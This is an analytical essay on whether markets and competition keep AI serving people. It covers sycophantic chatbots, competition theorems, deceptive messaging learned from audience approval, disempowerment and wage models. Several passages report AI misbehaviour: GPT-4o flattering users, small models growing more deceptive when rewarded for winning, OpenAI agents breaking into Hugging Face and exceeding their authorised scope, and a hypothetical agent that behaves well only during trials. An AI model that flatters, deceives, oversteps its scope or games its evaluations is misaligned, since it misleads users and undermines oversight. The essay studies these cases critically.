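On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o again because only 0.1% of users, by its count, still chose it on a given day. That figure may understate the model's popularity, since only subscribers could choose it, from a menu of older models. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still build on it, and Ibrahim and colleagues used it for experiments that ran until April.

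Users helped produce the flattering update through their ratings, then helped get rid of it by complaining. A person rating a reply is judging praise of herself, in private and in a second or two, whereas most of the people who complained were looking at praise of somebody else's bad idea. Flattery is probably much easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else, which may be why people reacted so quickly once the conversations were public.

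The protests of August and February are harder to interpret. People whose lives were better for having GPT-4o would protest at losing it, and so would people who had grown attached to it without benefiting. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment can grow in a month without any measurable benefit, so the strength of the protests doesn't show which group was larger. The company also made every decision itself, and although users influenced those decisions through ratings, complaints and subscriptions, the users who cared most did not get their way in February 2026.

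### What people learn

Defenders of P2 can reply that users' early preferences weaken. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as users tired of the warm ones and grew to like the cold ones. Very warm versions were less popular than moderately warm ones throughout. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 people after a year, and 108 of them had stopped using Character.AI.

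People didn't tire of flattery in the same way. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the flattering chatbot felt more and more understood by it over three weeks, and they rated it as more helpful than the alternatives throughout. One explanation is that people can judge a chatbot's manner after enough conversations, and can get bored of its jokes, but they can't judge the quality of its advice however long they use it, because they never see what would have happened if they had taken different advice.

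Some people do choose candid AI. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the flattering one to say that it gave the most objective advice, so they had apparently looked for objectivity and found it. A company could make a good profit serving this minority, but its product wouldn't protect people who prefer flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that developers would have to change the models themselves.

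People who don't check an AI themselves can rely partly on its reputation. Readers of the GPT-4o conversations posted in April 2025 needed no expertise to see that something was wrong with the model. But reputation depends on somebody noticing the fault, and a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable in every conversation may never produce an exchange worth posting.

### Customers who can check

The experiments so far leave out most of what businesses pay for, and businesses can often check the results of that work. A firm can run the software an AI system writes, a warehouse can count misdirected parcels, and an accountant can see whether the books balance. Firms can also try two systems on the same work for a month and have a specialist compare the results, which almost no one does with personal advice. A purchasing manager gains little from being flattered by a system that sorts parcels.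 Grilo's argument that buyers will pay more for what serves them is strongest for these purchases, at least as far as the buyer's own interests go.

Checking still costs money, and people skip it when it costs too much, so a faked picture like GPT-5.5's could get past a client. A program can also pass every test at delivery and contain a security hole that nobody finds for two years. As AI takes on longer and harder jobs, more of its work may become a credence good, because fewer people will have the skill or time to judge it, and under full automation this could be true of most work. Buyers might then have another AI system do the checking, and even the shopping, but they would have to choose that system well too.

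People's choices are a better guide to what benefits them when results appear soon, when they can compare those results with an alternative, and when a pleasant experience is not a large part of what they are paying for. Some common uses of AI rank roughly as follows on these criteria.

| Use | What the buyer can find out | Choice as a guide to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Software that must pass the buyer's own tests | Whether it works, within hours | Good, apart from hidden faults |
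| Routine office work | Errors, if somebody samples the output | Good where firms do sample it |
| Tutoring | Exam results, months later | Fair, if the school sets the exam |
| Medical or legal advice | The outcome, but rarely whether other advice would have been better | Poor without an expert check |
| Companionship | How it feels now, and its wider effects slowly if at all | Poor over the first few weeks |
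| Advice on personal conflicts | Whether it was pleasant to hear | Poor |

The ranking covers only the person who chooses, and a system that suits its buyer may still harm other people. The ranking can also change. If an independent laboratory published flattery scores, buyers could look up one quality that they otherwise can't judge even after using a system, much as crash tests let them do for cars. Developers could ask users for their opinion after a month as well as after a single reply. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, that alone would have removed more than half of the warm chatbots' lead in engagement.

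## Does competition between AI companies serve users?

A developer that asked users what they thought after a month could build a better chatbot, but it might lose money if a rival's more flattering chatbot sold better. Grilo accepts P3, the premise that suppliers gain by meeting demand for AI that benefits people, and Ellen disputes it. Recent research supports each position under different conditions, and much depends on what customers can find out before they choose.

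### Biased advisers in competition

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that companies with mixed motives can serve a user almost perfectly. In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs.

An example with two companies and invented numbers shows how this works. Half of the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B. Both companies' AI systems can tell which drug a patient needs, but the doctor can't. Each company scores 1 point for every patient who gets the right drug. Company A also gains 2 points each time the doctor prescribes drug A and loses 2 each time she prescribes drug B, while company B gains 2 for drug B and loses 2 for drug A. The doctor tries both systems and then picks one for all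 her patients.

| System the doctor uses | Patients who get the right drug | Company A's average score | Company B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends drug A | 50% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Always recommends drug B | 50% | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Recommends the right drug | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If company A were the only supplier, its system would recommend drug A for everybody, and the doctor would do no better than by guessing. With two suppliers, this can't last, because company B loses 1.5 points per patient while the doctor uses company A's system. Company B therefore gains by offering an accurate system, which she will prefer. If it offered one only slightly less biased than company A's, company A could win her back in the same way. Neither company can win her from a rival whose system is already accurate.

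The proof works because the two biases cancel out, so the companies' scores always add up to twice the doctor's success rate. Whenever that rate is below 100%, an accurate system would raise the total, so at least one company would gain by offering it.

The theorem covers any number of companies. Let u be the user's utility, meaning how well an action turns out for her in given circumstances, and let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k companies. The condition is that some weighted sum of the companies' utilities stays close to hers:

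|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

This must hold for every action and every state of the world. The weights w can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest gap. In equilibrium, when no company could do better by changing only its own system, a user who picks the best system gets utility within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so with an ε of 0.05 she would lose at most 0.1. In the doctor's case, each weight is one-half and ε is zero.

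No company has to share the user's interests for this to work. The condition becomes easier to meet as more companies with different biases enter the market.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect systems can match a person better than the best single system. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under a hundred rewordings of one prompt, and compared these ratings with its ratings under the original prompt. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single version. When they used average human film ratings as the target, the mixture had more than 70% less error. An unweighted average did badly. In small simulated markets, the user did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second company usually helped her a good deal.

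The hundred raters in the first test were one model given different instructions, and nobody paid them. Companies that all earn their money in the same way may not differ from each other as usefully as those raters did.

### Shared biases and capable users

Suppose that a fifth of the patients need no drug, and that both companies now get 2 points for a prescription for any drug. An accurate system would earn each company an average of 2.6 points. A system that prescribes the right drug to patients who need one and some drug to everyone else would earn each company an average of 2.8, but the doctor would be right only 80% of the time. Neither company gains by offering the accurate system, and adding a third company with the same interest wouldn't change that.

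AI companies may well share biases of this kind. If they all earn more when people spend longer with a chatbot, no company's interest offsets another's. Different business models could help. A company that sells advertising wants long sessions, while one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing power behind every reply and may prefer short ones. Users could benefit from having both in the market, even if neither company cares how they spend their time.

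The theorem also assumes a very capable user, who knows how well each system would serve her, uses it as well as possible and draws the correct conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and look for guarantees that hold under weaker assumptions about the participants. The experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that real users are far less capable than the theorem assumes, at least when they want advice about their own lives. The theorem also assumes that companies finalise their systems before the user chooses. An agent that kept adapting could behave well during the trial period and worse after the customer signed up.

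### Many users and personalised AI

The doctor was the only customer, but a real company serves people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users. It assumes that a company's interest in what one user does is separate from its interest in what the others do, and that the companies' biases balance out for each user. Under these assumptions, if companies can give each user a different version of their AI, every user gets nearly what a perfectly aligned system could offer her with the information the companies have in common.

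Competition can fail completely if each company gives every user the same version of its AI. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two users can either act on good information or do nothing. With illustrative figures, company 1 gains a quarter of a point if user 1 acts correctly and three-quarters of a point if user 2 does nothing. Company 2's gains are the same with the users swapped. A company can't inform one user without informing the other, and it would gain only a quarter of a point by informing both, instead of three-quarters by informing neither. Both companies therefore leave the users uninformed.

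With personalised systems, company 1 informs user 1 and company 2 informs user 2. Each company gets only a quarter of a point, but both users get good advice. This kind of competition is possible with chatbots that remember their users, but not with models that anyone can download. Memory could also help a company learn which flattery works on each user. The theorem assumes that users judge each system correctly, so it doesn't cover that danger.

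### Winning customers who can't check

Competition can serve well-informed users even when it pushes a company to be wrong more often. In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) study firms that sell predictions. Each user chooses a firm that is right about her, and picks at random if several are. In an invented example, one model is right about 70 of 100 users, and another is right about 60, including 24 whom the first gets wrong.

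If two firms both use the better model, each gets 35 customers. If one firm switches to the worse model, it gets 42, because it has 24 people to itself and splits another 36 evenly with its rival. The rival also gains customers, going from 35 to 52, and the number of people who get a correct prediction rises from 70 to 94. In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, this number reached its maximum with only a few firms.

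These users somehow know which firm is right about them, whereas the audience in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) sees only the message. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people who each chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then retrained the small models on the winning versions. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons.

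Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results of the second method.

| Share of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
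| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's posts, which contained less disinformation after training. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

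The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

El and Zou rewarded the models only for being chosen, so their experiment shows that deception can grow without anybody intending it. It is weaker evidence that deception wins customers, because Qwen's misleading pitches became 40% more common while its sales hardly improved. El and Zou also compared the trained models with models that had no extra training, so the retraining may account for part of the change. The relative increases sound larger than the absolute changes. The biggest, 188.6%, was a rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts from 1.7% to 4.8%.

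The simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review, as real customers can. Real shops are also subject to consumer law. These checks work much better for a watch case than for a campaign statement or a news report, which most readers can't verify. Collina's doctor knows how often each system is right, and P3 holds for customers like her. With an audience like El and Zou's, companies can gain by offering whatever sounds best.

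### Harm to people outside the sale

Even a customer who can check everything has little reason to pay to protect strangers. Ellen's two examples, tobacco and oil, differ in this respect. Tobacco companies hid the harm mainly from the people who bought cigarettes. Smokers who learned the truth had a selfish reason to quit, although second-hand smoke also hurt the people around them.

Oil is a purer case of an externality. A driver who burns a tank of petrol gets the whole benefit of the trip, but almost all of the climate damage falls on other people, many of them not yet born. She would still gain from driving even if she knew exactly how much harm it does. Hiding that harm probably did more to protect oil companies from voters and regulators than from their customers.

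AI can cause similar harm. A candidate who uses a model like El and Zou's gains votes but exposes the public to disinformation. El and Zou point out that organisations may have to answer for such harm only when a court finds them liable. Suppose an AI system earns its buyer $100 and does $300 of damage to strangers. Buyer and seller both gain from the deal, and a seller that refuses it loses the business to a rival. Only a government could impose a tax equal to the damage, known as a Pigouvian tax, which would turn the buyer's gain into a $200 loss.

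The competition theorems don't remove this problem, because their standard is a system perfectly aligned with its user. Competition therefore gives a user who wants to defraud pensioners nearly the best possible help.

### Products that people wish did not exist

Some products harm people who don't use them, which pushes those people to start. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use something they would prefer didn't exist. They tested the idea on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

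The researchers first asked student users how much money they would need to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. They then asked how much the students would need if the researchers also asked the other participants at their university to quit. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants, including themselves, to quit together.

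| Users' average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports that four weeks of TikTok were worth $55 to the average user by the usual measure of consumer surplus, but minus $24 compared with a campus where nobody had the app. The $79 gap is the average user's loss from being left out while everyone else stayed. Users most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. The paper compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave people worse off together.

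Users disagreed widely. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for a joint exit, but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to join a study about quitting, and they may have liked the apps less than other students did. General hostility to phones doesn't explain the results, however. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, people valued them highly, and only 5% wished they didn't exist.

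AI is more likely to trap its users when they are competing with one another. A chatbot that suggests recipes does no harm to people who cook without it. But if every applicant for a job uses AI to write a polished letter, anyone who stops will fall behind, even though they would all have the same chances, and save the subscription fee, if nobody used it. Competition between suppliers makes the trap worse, because when one supplier improves its product, applicants who don't have the new version must upgrade to keep up. The suppliers might not notice the problem, since they would see only rising sales and customers who stay.

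Companies can also profit from making life worse for people who don't buy their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles that mark the sender as an outsider. An AI company could similarly make its agents slow or awkward when they deal with people who have no agent.

### Whether AI companies hold back

AI companies may be in a trap too, if each would slow down for safety only when its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy reflects the competitive pressure that Hendrycks described.

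OpenAI did slow down later in the year. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused the training of its latest models after further incidents. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI has since launched its GPT-6.2 models, so the delay was short.

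These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, and they count against the view that competition rules out all restraint. But they followed failures that also threatened the company. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other firms can expect lawsuits and investigations. Grilo's argument predicts restraint in such cases. A harder test of P3 would be a company withdrawing a profitable and obedient system because it harmed strangers, which OpenAI's pauses did not involve. Anthropic's new policy suggests that restraint is least likely when rivals are close behind, which is also when it would most hurt a company's position.

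Customers could make restraint more profitable by leaving companies whose conduct they object to. This should be easier than leaving TikTok, because a rival chatbot does much the same job and a user's friends don't have to move with her. However, one cancelled subscription changes little, and people who stay benefit just as much if the company improves. A business that has built its software around one company's models would pay far more to switch than an individual user would. If the people who leave were using the chatbot for free, the company may even save money, because it no longer pays for the computing power behind their replies.

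## Who will have the money to choose?

Customers need money to reward or punish an AI company through what they buy. P4 is the premise that under full automation people will keep their purchasing power and keep making the decisions. One could fail without the other, since a family could be rich but leave every purchase to an AI agent, or shop carefully but have almost nothing to spend.

### Firms buy on behalf of their customers

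A bakery wants an oven because people want bread. Economists call this derived demand, and much of the demand for AI is also derived, because it comes from firms that hope to cut their costs. Customers influence what the bakery buys only through what they spend.

People have money to spend mainly because they work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of American GDP at about 60%, a figure that has hardly changed in a century.

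A firm can use AI to assist its workers or to replace them, and its customers may not notice which. Suppose an insurer employs a claims handler who costs $60,000 a year. One AI system costs $5,000 a year and lets her handle a quarter more claims, which is worth $15,000, so the insurer gains $10,000. Another costs $30,000 and does her whole job, so the insurer dismisses her and gains $30,000. If the second system cost $55,000, the insurer would keep her and buy the first. Her preferences about which tasks to automate don't affect the result unless she can credibly threaten to leave.

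The insurer loses almost no business by dismissing her, because she buys at most one policy from it. If every employer did the same, they would all lose customers who had wages to spend, but no single firm has a reason to prevent that. The economy would not have to shrink. As Korinek noted, the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, could spend the money instead, and firms would then serve their wants.

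### Wages when computers can do any job

It is not obvious how far wages would fall. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a model in which people can still earn a living even when machines can do everything. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work through robots, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves, because the computing power needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere.

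A worker is then worth the computing power that she saves. If it would take $40,000 of computing a year to replace an electrician, no employer will pay him more than that, but employers gain by hiring him for anything less. When machines can do all the work, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Total wages are A × H, so labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). With A and H both set at 1:

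| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero while wages stay the same, though this may take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. But the physical limit on computing may be as high as 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

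Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as they used to. Wages outside the zone must be at least equal to that output, because otherwise the move would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already produces as much as possible.

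The proof depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. Workers in a real AI-free zone would also need land and electricity, and they would have to outbid the machines for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that if it didn't, returns on land would rise, so total income from wages and rents would still go up. That helps people who own land, but tenants could face both lower wages and higher rents, as they do in Korinek's model, where people and machines compete for a fixed amount of land.

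The proof also doesn't guarantee any particular worker's pay. When machines learn the last task that only she could do, her pay drops to the cost of the computing that would replace her. If computing power is scarce, these changes come gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and software limits automation, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and some people suddenly lose much of their income while others briefly earn a large premium.

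Robots might also remain expensive. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that some abstract reasoning is easier for computers than walking or folding laundry. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds separate costs for mental and physical tasks to Restrepo's equations, and concludes that people could keep a positive share of income by doing physical work that machines do badly. Nobody has yet estimated those costs across occupations. This also describes an economy without full automation, since full automation by definition includes cheap robots.

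The level of wages and labour's share of income matter to P4 in different ways. If wages hold up but labour's share falls, people could go on buying roughly what they buy now, but their spending would make up a shrinking part of all spending and so have less and less influence on which AI systems spread.

### Paying for the human touch

People might keep a large share of income if customers insist on buying some things from other people. The economist Philip Trammell takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers with the following utility, where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide:

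u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can add up to 10 units of happiness and people only 1, but labour's share of spending can still approach 100%, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that nobody wants more of them. People who already have all the clothes and appliances they want would rather buy a concert ticket. If labour (L) stays at 1, it receives about 9% of spending when capital (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

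Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. With some spending, such as on weapons, lawsuits and advertising, people want more than their rivals have. And some people might never have enough machines, such as somebody who wants to live longer or a philanthropist who wants to create happy artificial minds.

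His best argument is that people who spend an evening at a concert give up whatever else they could be doing, and machines may offer something much better. Most people wouldn't ride a slow, bumpy horse to work even if the ride were free. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector currently makes up 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages come to less than 0.6%.

A high labour share could also coexist with widespread poverty. If a few star performers collected most of what people spent on human work, the labour share would be high, but P4 would still be false for almost everybody else.

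### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to the owners of machines, who has money to spend will depend on who owns the machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Patel, looks at who owns American shares now.

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock owned by households, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
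| Poorest half | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, typically a modest home. Trammell and Patel expect such homes to gain little value from automation, because a cheap house doesn't help to make robots and isn't a luxury that a very rich person would buy.

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on what they save. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the returns on hammers fell and wages rose. If robots could swing the hammers, the rich could keep accumulating them without lowering the returns or raising wages.

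Small differences in returns would compound into large differences in wealth. If a rich family's wealth grows at 10% a year and a poorer family's at 5%, a gap of 100 to 1 becomes about 1,000 to 1 in 50 years. Wealthy investors can already buy into young companies before they go public, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Better AI advice might help small savers catch up, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap entirely.

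Poor countries face a similar problem. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by combining underused workers with imported machines and know-how. This stops working when workers are no longer scarce. Some countries could sell oil or minerals, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the poorest countries' resources.

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that Trammell and Patel skip over the more likely outcomes. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income from about 30% to 60% or 70%, but argues that the share can reach 100% only if capital is a perfect substitute for labour or grows for ever. Capital will grow for ever only if each new machine, however many there are, earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward investors for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because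 it makes last year's machines obsolete. An investor who wants a 4% return on chips that lose 30% of their value in a year must earn 34% on them that year.

This objection also applies to Restrepo, because he assumes that computing power will keep growing. It may not be decisive, since a robot factory that could build a copy of itself in six months would earn far more than 34% a year, at least until it ran short of land or materials. Restrepo's equation also contradicts Albrecht's claim that labour would be worthless if machines could substitute for it perfectly, because people in Restrepo's model are perfectly replaceable and still earn a wage.

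Whether workers' share of income falls to 30% or to nearly zero matters less for P4 than one might expect. At 30%, workers as a group would keep half of today's share, and their spending would still influence what firms made. But the other 70% would go to owners, and the poorer half of Americans own almost no income-producing assets, so they would receive almost none of it.

### Markets count dollars

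Markets give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. Suppose all income came from shares, and Americans received it in proportion to the shares they owned in 2023. The average member of the richest 1% would have 2,700 times the income of the average member of the poorer half. A company could then earn as much from one rich person who spent 1% of her income on an AI gardener as from 27 poor people who spent all of theirs on an AI doctor.

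P2 and P3 could both hold here. The AI gardener is a human-benefiting AI because its owner enjoys the garden, but most people would still go without a doctor.

Today's markets have a milder form of the same bias, because wages spread purchasing power more widely than share ownership does. Trammell and Patel propose replacing wages in this role with a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, which depends on P6.

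### Gradual disempowerment

Concentrated ownership would at least leave some people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that nobody would be. They argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them. If that need fades, humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power.

People sometimes influence the economy deliberately, as when they boycott a company, go on strike, refuse to work for an arms manufacturer or give to charity. But most of their influence is unintended. Millions of people buy food and rent flats without trying to steer the economy, and firms respond because it is profitable. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

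AI could weaken people's influence as both workers and consumers. A strike is useless against a firm that can run without its staff, and a harmful industry that struggles to attract capable people could easily obtain capable AI. People without wages would also have less to spend.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes four pressures on firms to hand over work and decisions to AI. A company that checks everything its AI does will be slower than its competitors. A firm can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must pay social contributions and a minimum wage for a human worker but bear few comparable costs for an AI system. And once people expect a machine to take over a profession, they stop training for it, and the resulting shortage makes the machine more necessary. This could happen well before machines are good enough to do the job.

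This leads to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People might live comfortably on dividends or state payments, and GDP would grow quickly, but the machine economy would take a rising share of resources. This would be compatible with Restrepo's account, in which wages stay level while the rest of the economy grows.

Absolute disempowerment would be much worse. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy produced more than ever. Firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on, because too few customers could pay for the goods. Entertainment and medicines might remain cheap, because producing them takes mostly thought. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor control.

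Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may be unable to stop this process, because the same companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and states would need their citizens less. They conclude that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

The thesis explains well why workers would lose influence, but it is less clear about why AI systems, rather than their owners, would gain it. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI might end up controlling much of the economy's resources, and that some systems might in effect own themselves. But when a machine replaces a worker, the machine's owner normally receives her salary.

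### Can people live off their capital?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages but argues that some will still own capital and can have highly capable AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly make more AI workers. If AI systems still earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

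Davidson concludes that the economic argument leads to a heavy concentration of wealth among a few people, not to the loss of all human control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than a small group taking nearly all power, or AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. He also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI advisers could warn them.

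One answer from defenders of the thesis is that many people can't buy the investments that matter most. Ordinary savers in the United States and Canada have mostly been unable to buy shares in the leading AI companies while those companies were private. But the same restrictions apply to AI systems, so this argument suggests that rich investors will pull ahead of poor ones, as Davidson expects.

A member of Kulveit's team made a stronger version of the argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, drawing on a post called *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and people with shares in a broad range of existing companies may not own any of it. AI systems would be the first to identify where the new wealth was coming from, and the human share of capital could then fall towards zero. Owners would avoid this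 if their AI advisers shared that information with them, so the argument depends on advisers serving their clients imperfectly.

Another answer is that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson's side points out that they always have. The reply to that, which seems to me the hardest to dismiss,

 is that wages give people something to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings to theft or a bad law can go back to work on Monday. A pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry, and under full automation everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

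Defenders also point out that formal ownership can outlast real control. British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has little say over how the government spends the money. Critics of the comparison reply that kings didn't gradually become ceremonial without a fight. Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. On that reading, owners would notice a challenge from AI systems, and the systems would have to defeat them.

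Davidson himself describes how owners might not resist. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and people get ahead by using AI that pursues its own preferences some of the time. They come to believe this is fine because the belief suits them, and they choose AI products that play down the drawbacks. Careful people keep some of their money but are a shrinking minority. He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected, though still less likely than a concentration of power.

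Both sides agree that most people own little and would lose their wages. They disagree about whether the few remaining owners would keep control. Davidson defends the owners by saying that an owner can stay competitive if she lets her AI make as much money as possible without oversight. She would keep her property but, like the investment fund described earlier, she would have selected a growth-maximising AI, which weakens Grilo's claim. Her wealth would serve human welfare only when she took some out and spent it.

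### When AI agents shop and hire

An owner who lets an AI system manage her investments still has her money but no longer decides where to invest it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen with hiring, choosing suppliers and consumer purchases. Humans would still be paying, but AI systems would increasingly make the choices.

AI agents could help people make better choices. An agent can read every safety report and contract, which few shoppers have time to do, and it has no reason to favour a chatbot for flattering the agent's owner. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI that truly serves people could give them more control over their lives. In Lo and Zhao's terms, a good agent would raise targeting accuracy.

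A bad AI shopping agent could make everybody's choices worse at once. Suppose a million households each choose between two kettles, one slightly better than the other. Some people prefer the colour of the worse kettle, and others pick whichever they see first, but many of these quirks cancel out and the better kettle sells more. If all the households use the same agent, and it tends to pick the first item on a list, the kettle at the top sells a million. The manufacturers will then spend their money on getting to the top of the list.

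An agent's preference for a style of writing could have a similar effect. If a shopping agent favoured product descriptions written by a language model, every seller would need a language model to write them. If a recruiter's AI system favoured applications in its own style, applicants would pay for the same system. The writing tools would spread because other AI systems favoured their output, whether or not the products or the new employees were any better. Kulveit and colleagues foresee this in culture, where songs and ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on could crowd out others, and human artists might start working for an AI audience. Trammell lists marketing aimed at AI buyers among the contests that could absorb a growing share of spending.

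Much also depends on who supplies the agent. A shopper who pays for her own can expect it to look for low prices. A free one from an online shop may steer her towards whatever earns the shop most. She will find this hard to tell because she never sees the products it rejected, but she could occasionally test it on a purchase she knows a lot about.

Households can be slow about this because no rival household will put them out of business. A family that insists on approving every purchase over $100 will lose a few minutes a week, whereas a wholesaler that made its staff approve every order over $100 might lose customers to one that didn't.

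## Can those who spend on human welfare keep pace with those who only reinvest?

An owner who spends money on people has less left to invest than a rival who puts every dollar back into machines, so the rival's share of the economy will grow. P5 is the premise that people who pay for human benefit can keep pace with such rivals. An owner's own dinners, holidays and medical bills also reduce what she can invest, so a selfish owner who enjoys her money falls behind too.

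### Which owners survive

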